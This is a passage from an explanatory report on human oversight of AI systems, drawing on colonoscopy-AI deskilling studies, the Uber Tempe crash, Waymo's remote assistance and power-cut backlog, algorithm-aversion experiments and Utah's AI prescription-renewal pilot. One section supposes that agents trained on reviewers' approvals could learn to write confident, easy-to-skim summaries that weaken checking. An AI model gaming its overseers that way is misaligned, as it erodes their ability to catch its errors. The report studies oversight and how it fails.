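| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate was about the same afterwards as before, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the AI. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed, but the estimates are still fairly uncertain, and the result for this group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

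The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, and the number of advanced ones per examination didn't fall, so doctors there may mainly have missed small adenomas. The Norwegian measure leaves out anything under 5 millimetres, so it might not have detected that.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that developers of the AI were on the research team.

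A clinic also has to weigh any decline in doctors' unaided skill against the benefit of the AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If the AI is always on, patients may benefit overall even if doctors become worse without it. The decline would harm patients whose doctor has to work unaided, perhaps because the system has failed or another hospital doesn't have it, and patients whose growths the AI misses. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group had already become worse through using it. Zhou considers this hard to support without knowing more about how each trial was run.

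### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish study to support a broader claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who oversee agents need to know the work, keep track of what the agent is doing and judge it critically, and that long use of AI weakens these abilities. They add that the problem could reinforce itself if developers train agents on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, an agent could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers would then check even less.

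They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise and follow as they happen. This is a good reason to expect that overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time.

The medical evidence best supports the narrower claim that AI can make people worse at noticing errors while they are using it. The Dratsch and eye-tracking experiments both suggest this. Evidence of lasting harm is much weaker, since one study of colonoscopy found a decline and two found none. None of these studies tests the plausible hypothesis that poor approvals train agents to be harder to oversee.

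Agents could erode people's skills more than medical AI does. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies still moved the camera and examined the bowel themselves. A developer whose agent writes all the code gets far less practice, so Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade applies more strongly. But overseeing an agent is partly a separate skill. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of refunds may learn which mistakes the agent tends to make, even while getting slower at processing refunds by hand. The colonoscopy studies measured doctors' ability to do the job alone, so they can't show whether people get better or worse at catching an AI's errors with practice.

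A direct test would randomly assign people to supervise an agent or do the same work themselves for six months. Both groups would then review the same agent runs, some with planted errors. If the supervisors caught fewer of those errors, that would be strong evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' claim. If they caught more, organisations would have less reason to rotate people out of supervising.

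Some of the precautions that Mitchell and colleagues propose take little enough work to adopt without waiting for proof. People could regularly do the task without AI, and reviewers could record their own view before they see the system's. If radiologists in MASAI had read an extra 5% of the AI group's scans without seeing the AI's marks or scores, they would have used about 2,650 of the 48,000 readings that the AI saved. Those scans would have contained only about 17 of the cancers found at screening, too few to tell whether any radiologist was getting worse at finding cancer. To measure that, a programme would have to mix in old scans with confirmed cancers.

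## Remote workers answering robotaxis' requests for help

A person supervising a self-driving car may have two seconds to prevent a death, much less time than a radiologist can spend on a doubtful scan. Companies testing such cars put a safety operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the car went wrong. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now carries passengers with nobody in that seat. Its cars drive themselves and send questions to workers in distant offices when the software is uncertain what to do.

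### The operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency, investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

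| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The car switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of its way |
| 1.2 | The car recognises an emergency but holds back its brakes for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
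| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her movement. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator in emergencies.

The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. It gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for doing too little about a well-known risk. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and attention fades during this kind of uneventful watching.

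Uber had also removed a safeguard against such lapses when it went from two people in each car to one, about five months before the crash. It rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointing at its operators, even though it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. After the crash, Uber put the second person back and installed a system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

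The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved the woman. Uber had switched it off during tests, partly because its radar and the self-driving system's radar could interfere with each other. Uber relied instead on a person, who got bored. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the braking would have worked.

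### Advice from a distance

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. When the car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to whichever qualified worker is free. The worker, who doesn't watch the car continuously, might check whether it is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle, then move on to another car's question.

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said the remote workers who answer its cars' requests for help can't steer, brake or accelerate. The car stays in control while it waits, usually resolves the problem before anyone answers, and can reject the advice. Waymo has one tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of the letter had never used it outside training. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Markey's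 office, Tesla allows its remote workers to drive a car at up to 10 mph.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to about 1.8 minutes of paid time per ride, including idle time and tasks unrelated to driving. Remote assistance is far cheaper than a safety operator, who would have to be there for the whole ride, but only because most cars don't need help at the same time.

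About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. A US team handles collisions and deals with the police. Markey's office objects that the overseas workers needn't hold a US driving licence and that their connection is slower. A typical message takes 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 for the US offices. The extra tenth of a second matters little when a worker is giving advice that takes several seconds to prepare, though it would matter a great deal if the worker were steering. Knowledge of US road rules seems a more serious concern, though Waymo says it trains the overseas workers on local rules.

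Sometimes a car needs a driver immediately. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their workers step in. Waymo argued that the raw number isn't very informative, because the cars resolve most questions without help, and that competitors could learn from it. Both points are reasonable, but without that number outsiders can't tell whether a company has enough workers. Waymo also withheld details of any incidents in which a worker's advice had contributed to a crash or near miss.

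### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation helped leave about a third of San Francisco without power, and traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

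Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. On the day of the power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had coped well early on. As the power cut continued into the evening, more cars requested confirmation and the workers fell behind. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams.

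Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was small. One car waiting briefly at a junction does little harm, but many cars waiting at once can block emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. San Francisco cited three events in a filing to the state regulator in which self-driving cars directly affected the fire department's response.

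It is unclear how many cars got stuck. Local News Matters put the number at over 1,500, but that would be about half of the national fleet Waymo reported two months later, so the figure may be a count of stops rather than separate cars.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports that view, since the cars could cross dark junctions and the company hadn't prepared for so many requests at once. But the software also determined when a car requested help and what it did while it waited. A legal scholar quoted by Stanford CIS says that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, where a person has to be ready to take over.

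Waymo paused its service during the power cut. It has since changed its system to alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders.

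The fleet-wide message replaces thousands of small human decisions with one. This removes the queue, but a wrong instruction could reach every car, so the decision deserves far more care than any single confirmation did. The message also covers only power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, which might block roads and cut communications as well as power.

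### How 25 workers fall behind

A simple model shows how quickly the queue can grow. The average number of busy workers is:

cars × questions per car per hour × minutes per answer ÷ 60

If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 workers are busy on average. A company with 25 on duty seems to have plenty. If the cars ask independently, the number of questions per minute has a standard deviation of about four, so 25 is two standard deviations above the average.

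If the lights went out and each car requested help ten times an hour, the company would need 167 workers to answer 10,000 requests an hour. Its 25 workers can answer 1,500, so the backlog would grow by 8,500 an hour.

The backlog can grow that fast only if cars keep driving and sending requests while they wait. If each car stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't be longer than the number of cars, but stopped cars fill the streets. The workers answer 25 requests a minute, and each car then drives for six minutes before it has to ask again. Once the queue stops growing, only 150 of the 1,000 cars are moving. Another 25 are getting an answer, and the other 825 are waiting their turn, which takes 33 minutes.

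In this example, the workers could keep up if the cars resolved at least 85% of their own questions before a worker spent any time on them. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority", but it hasn't said whether they did so during the power cut.

On ordinary days, a bigger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare workers. If 10,000 cars each request help once an hour, the company needs 167 workers on average, with a standard deviation of about 13, or 8% of the average, down from 25% for a smaller fleet. But a power cut affects all the cars in an area at once, so their requests no longer average out. A manager who plans from ordinary days could underestimate how many spare workers the fleet needs.

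Waymo's spare capacity is unknown. Its 70 workers could answer 1.4 questions per car per hour across 3,000 cars if each answer took a minute, or 8.4 if each took ten seconds. The true capacity is lower because some of the workers have other duties.

The same thing could happen to a shop whose refund agents pass uncertain cases to a person. If a supplier changes its order form, all the agents may need help on the same morning. The shop should test its review desk with a surge of related questions and decide in advance what the agents will do if nobody answers. Delays are less urgent for the shop than for a robotaxi in a traffic lane, because a refund can usually wait until the next day.

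Waymo has had trouble in unusual conditions since then. KQED reported that more than 30 of its cars got stuck in a parking area at the fireworks on 4 July 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. Neither report attributes the problems to a shortage of remote workers, and more staff might not have helped if the cars had no safe way out.

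### Errors that the car doesn't ask about

Remote assistance is a form of escalation, so a worker can correct an error only if the car requests help. It would have been unlikely to help the Uber car in Tempe. For most of the 5.6 seconds after the car detected the woman, it predicted that she would stay out of its way, so nothing would have prompted a request. When it recognised the danger, only 1.2 seconds remained, which is less time than a remote worker takes to answer.

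Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). If the software wrongly determines with high confidence that a car may pass, no worker sees the decision. The pattern came to light only after the school district, which has cameras on its buses, reported the passes. Waymo tried to fix the problem by updating the software in 3,067 vehicles.

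A month after the recall, a Waymo did request help with a school bus, and the remote worker gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the incident, which took place in Austin on 12 January. The empty car correctly stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, then sent a remote worker a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

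Here the human check turned a correct action into an error. Waymo says the car can reject bad advice, but that offers little protection in such a case, because the car asks for help when it is uncertain. A safer rule would have the car accept a "yes" at once but require a second opinion before acting on a "no", because waiting behind a bus delays the car by a minute, while passing one could kill a child.

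Markey's office asked whether the worker held a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The worker was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the mistake. Five cars that weren't Waymos also passed the bus, which suggests that drivers on the scene were no more reliable. One incident can't show how often remote workers are wrong, and Waymo doesn't publish the workers' error rate.

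### A strong safety record

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. They compare its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are worked out from the published reductions:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
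| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is uncertain because it had only three. But even if the expected number were nine, its rate would still be about 85% below that of human drivers. Its rate of crashes that injured a pedestrian was 93% lower than theirs.

Waymo produced this comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator and publishes enough detail for others to repeat the work. The human figures need several adjustments. For example, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach police records. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall to about 700, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes.

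The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results don't show how the cars would perform on other roads. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reported that California had just barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of safety incidents.

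Crash rates also miss some kinds of harm. They don't count the car that passed the school bus, because it didn't hit anyone, or a robotaxi that delays a fire engine. These harms would have to be very large to outweigh more than 800 avoided injury crashes, but a city has good reason to count them separately.

The record shows that a car can be much safer than human drivers without a person watching it all the time. But remote workers were available for every mile in the data, so we can't tell from it how much they contribute. To measure their contribution, Waymo could replay past requests in simulation and compare what the car would have done with and without the advice.

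### What moves public trust

People took more than 400,000 paid Waymo rides a week in early 2026, so many are willing to use a car with no driver. The number of rides doesn't measure public trust, because it leaves out everyone who refuses to ride, and some passengers may care more about the price or the wait than about safety.

Remote workers probably weren't what persuaded many of those passengers to trust the cars. Markey's office describes their role as largely unknown to the public before its investigation in 2026, by which time Waymo had provided 20 million rides. The office offers no survey to support this, but if it is right, most passengers can't have been relying on workers they had never heard of. Learning about the workers could even reduce trust, since Markey took their existence as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are.

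The safety record is a more plausible reason for the growth in ridership, but Waymo was also expanding to more cities and putting more cars on the road, so the growth can't be credited to the crash figures. San Francisco's supervisors remained sceptical in March 2026 despite a strong record, because they were worried about the next emergency, and low crash rates don't address that concern.

Riding in the cars may also build trust. A survey that found more trust among riders than among other people wouldn't prove this, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to try one. To test it fairly, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone before and after. They could also tell some volunteers about the remote workers and show others the crash figures, to separate the three effects. Researchers have run similar experiments with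 forecasting software, where they could vary how much control people had over the result.

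## Forecasters who could adjust an algorithm's answer

In the forecasting experiments, some people could change the software's answers and others couldn't, and researchers counted how many in each group chose to rely on it. Robotaxi passengers' choices don't show whether more control would make people more willing to ride, because passengers can't change how the car drives.

In this research, an "algorithm" is any formula that turns data into a forecast, usually a simple statistical model. It is far simpler than an AI agent, but its users also have to decide whether to rely on a system that will sometimes be wrong.

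### Losing faith after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on when people give up on a model. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates. Before the paid forecasts, some people made 15 practice forecasts, some watched the model make them, and some did both, learning the true result each time. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

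The model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own, and would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who hadn't. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, although their errors were nearly twice the model's. In three of the four experiments that made the comparison, even people who had watched the model beat the human forecaster were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

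Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. They compare it to a driver who excuses their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a satnav that makes the same mistake. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had only watched the model make forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts didn't fall significantly after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

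Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose to rely on it, so the aversion isn't a general dislike of machines. It starts when people see the model err, as anyone who uses an agent for long enough will. People were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. That comparison is across separate experiments, but it suggests that aversion may be strongest among those whose work the system would replace.

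### A small right to adjust

In the follow-up study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to keep people using an algorithm that forecast better than they did. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real American high school students to predict the students' percentile scores on a maths test. A model built on data from thousands of students used the same nine facts, and participants knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

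In the laboratory, people earned a $5 bonus if their own average error was 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for every further 5 percentiles. An online version paid a tenth as much. Before starting, most participants had to commit either to their own forecasts, made without seeing the model's, or to the model on the terms offered to their group:

| Terms for using the model | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
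|---|---:|---:|
| No changes | 32% | 47% |
| Change every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Change every forecast by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Change every forecast by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% | Not tested |

Almost as many forecasters used the model when they could adjust its answers slightly (68%) as when they could adjust them more (71%). With about 200 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance, though the true gap might be as large as 12 points. Allowing even the smaller adjustment raised use of the model by 21 points over allowing none.

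Yet people who can change a forecast by at most 2 percentiles can't correct much. Even if they always moved it the full 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall only from 17.5 percentiles to about 15.5. In practice, they changed forecasts by an average of 1.33 percentiles when allowed up to 2, and by an average of 5 when allowed up to 10.

Being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use those made by another person. In another experiment, with 2,014 people, the right to adjust by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People seem to want a say in any forecast that determines their pay.

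### Better results from more use

People who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than those who couldn't. Dietvorst and colleagues trace this to more of them using the model. A further experiment with 818 people shows how little the adjustments themselves contributed. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Their average errors in the second round were:

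| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---:|
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |
| Model, no changes | 18.20 |
| Model, changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model, unlimited changes | 20.25 |

The difference between 17.90 and 18.20 could easily be due to chance, so small changes had no noticeable effect on accuracy. People who could make unlimited changes had larger errors. People chose their own method in this round, so better forecasters may have favoured some methods. But in the first round, when the researchers assigned methods at random, people who had to accept the model's forecasts also did significantly better than those who could change them freely.

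A short calculation shows how a useless right to adjust can still improve results. Let s be the share of people who use the model, m their average error, and h the average error of people who rely on themselves:

average error = s·m + (1 − s)·h

This example assumes an average error of 18.2 percentiles for the model (m) and 24.5 for people forecasting without it (h). If 47% of people use the model, the group's average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If being allowed to adjust the model's forecasts raises that share to 70%, and the adjustments make the forecasts no better or worse, the average falls to about 20.1 because fewer people ignore the model. Adjustments that made the model's forecasts about 2 percentiles worse would cancel this gain. In the second round, unlimited adjustments were associated with errors about 2 percentiles larger.

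The accuracy gain disappeared in one experiment, which an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues describes. It used the airline passenger task with 1,040 people. Letting people overrule the model on 10 of 20 states raised its use from 47% to 77%, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of the group that couldn't change anything.

People can therefore become more willing to use a system without catching more of its errors. If a shop let its staff change an agent's refunds by up to 5%, they would probably be happier to work with the agent and might correct a few amounts, but they couldn't fix a refund for the wrong order. The shop may still gain if the agent is more accurate than the staff, because more of them will use it. In all of these experiments, the model performed better than the participants. The same small concession might make people just as willing to use a system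 that performed worse than they did.

Control also affected what people chose next. Even after learning how far off the first forecasts had been, more than 80% of each group chose to keep using the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. People may need less control once they have had some, much as experienced users of coding agents turn to automatic approval. However, the group without control had made no forecasts of its own, so its members hadn't seen how poorly they would do.

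The draft also concluded that people are more forgiving of a model's errors when they can adjust its forecasts. After participants learned their results, satisfaction fell less among those who could adjust the model. The published version omits this conclusion. Participants gave the later satisfaction ratings after reading about two other methods, so the change might not have been a reaction to the errors.

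### The effect in other experiments

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Of those who couldn't change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 37 percentage points.

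They also showed half the participants charts of how the model worked. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. The charts could plausibly have changed that share by anywhere from an 11-point decrease to an 18-point increase. Participants saw the charts only once and may not have studied them, so better explanations might do more. But being allowed to change the model's answer had a clear effect even without an explanation.

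*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* found that letting people change an algorithm's output reduced their aversion to it more than letting them influence its inputs. People who use an AI agent might therefore value editing a draft more than writing the agent's instructions, although the instructions could affect many more drafts.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a much smaller effect on use. Their 292 participants did the student forecasting task but chose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's, after learning that the two were equally accurate on average. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust the estimate, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. The increase may have been small because most people already preferred the algorithm, and because they could also adjust the other person's estimate.

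The adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when people had to accept the algorithm's estimate and 18.0 when they could change it. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply approving what they saw. But they changed estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off slightly less often than the others (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts.

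A reviewer should do the opposite. The participants' behaviour is easier to understand because they had no information that the algorithm lacked. Neither they nor the algorithm could have identified a student who did far better than the nine facts suggested. Wrong advice can also make a person's own judgement worse. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in people who judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system.

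People can do better when they have information the algorithm lacks. A manager might know, for example, that a big customer is about to cancel. The earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues cites research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large changes to an algorithm's forecasts reduced errors, while their small changes didn't help. In that situation, a tight limit would block the useful changes and allow only the small ones that don't help. A limit makes more sense for people who have only the algorithm's data.

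### When the pair beats the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

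The effect sizes below are in Hedges' g, the measure Microsoft's researchers used in their studies of agent records. A positive number means the pair did better than what it was compared with.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
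| Same, when creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, when people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Human-AI pairs gained most when the person was better at the task than the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

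Creative work, such as writing text or making images, also looked more promising than choosing between options. The average gain on creative work could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or refusing a command is a choice between options, while editing a draft reply is closer to creative work. But reviewers can improve replies on average and still miss the rare harmful mistake.

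The last row is the most relevant to an organisation whose agent already outperforms its staff, and the result is discouraging. That row will apply to more tasks as AI improves. However, in over 95% of the systems studied, the person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision, so they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only stop an action has fewer ways to do harm, though they may still stop correct actions. Average accuracy scores also tend to count every error equally. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the agent on a few minor decisions but prevents one ruinous payment may lower average accuracy and still be worth the cost.

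People in these experiments also had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

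With such feedback, the pair did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17). The evidence is tentative, because the 95% credible interval for the difference of 0.34 runs from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Explanations may help only if people can find out how often the explained answers are right. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could account for the pattern.

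People seem more likely to keep using a model after this kind of feedback if they can combine its forecasts with their own. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, they had to choose between the model and themselves for every forecast after the feedback, and they abandoned the model. In the later experiments, which allowed a mix of the two, most people kept using the model after seeing it err. An organisation that tells reviewers how often an agent is wrong should probably also let them use it for some cases and not others.

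### Trust and trustworthiness

*What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) uses a common definition of trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor them. A person's trust in a system is therefore distinct from the system's trustworthiness. Letting forecasters adjust the model's answer by up to 2 percentiles raised trust, in that more of them staked their pay on the model, but it did almost nothing to make the model more trustworthy.

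Results also depend on how researchers measure trust. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) treats it as an attitude. In the study, 320 people rated imaginary decisions, such as a prison sentence or a meal plan, made by an AI or by a person with AI advice. Participants gave higher ratings to processes with an understandable model and information about its training and testing. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, understanding the model made little difference to whether people used it. The tasks were very different, but an explanation that improves a company's survey scores may not increase use.

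*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) found a similar gap. It recorded how far people trusted an AI system in 392 trials and whether they would reject its help, check its work or hand the task over. They said they would hand it over in only 12.2% of trials. Even when they rated their trust as high, they chose to keep control 79.3% of the time. High trust in an agent therefore doesn't mean people want to stop checking it. But the study recorded intentions, and someone who plans to check every answer may still approve some without reading them after reviewing many.

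*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI system for reviewing scientific literature that makes users stop at mandatory checkpoints. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users (35%) still reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The paper also cites earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs that made people think before accepting an answer reduced over-reliance, but users liked them less. A company that picks the check its users like best could therefore catch fewer errors.

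All of this concerns the trust of the person using the algorithm, not the person affected by the decision. A student whose score someone predicts, or a patient who receives a drafted reply, has no right to adjust anything, and human review gives some control to a stranger. The adjustment experiments don't show whether that reassures them. The nearest evidence comes from Sele and Chugunova, who asked their participants, most of them young and well disposed towards technology, how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), the average answer was 75. The participants' own changes had just made the forecasts worse, though they had received no feedback showing this.

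An organisation can count errors with and without the human check instead of going by feeling. Surveys suggest that many organisations were slow to adopt even simple algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists, in which only 31% used algorithms to make predictions, and a 2003 survey of 240 firms, in which many didn't use them for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer forecasting errors. Distrust may have been one reason for the slow adoption, and a promised human check would help with that. It would not help with cost, habit or a lack of suitable software, which could also explain the slow adoption.

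The three kinds of trust don't always occur together. A clinic's doctors may like an AI drafting tool because they can edit every reply, and its patients may feel safe because a doctor signs each one. If the clinic takes this confidence as evidence that the editing works, it does so without checking how many errors the doctors miss.

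## Utah's staged removal of doctors from prescription renewals

Utah is trying to reduce doctors' review of prescription renewals in stages, as it learns how well an AI agent handles them. Around the turn of 2026, the company Doctronic began offering Utah patients an agent that interviews them and decides whether to renew their prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. At first, a doctor has to authorise every renewal. If the results are good enough, doctors will instead review renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually only a sample.

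The plan is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. State and federal laws don't normally allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules for 12 months, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

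### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the old label or the pill bottle. The agent reads the name, drug and dose from the photo, then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose, it escalates the case to a doctor.

The agent asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

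In every phase, patients can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where the prescriber could find it. The prescriber may therefore never learn of the renewal, despite being the person most likely to know, for example, that the patient was due to come off the drug.

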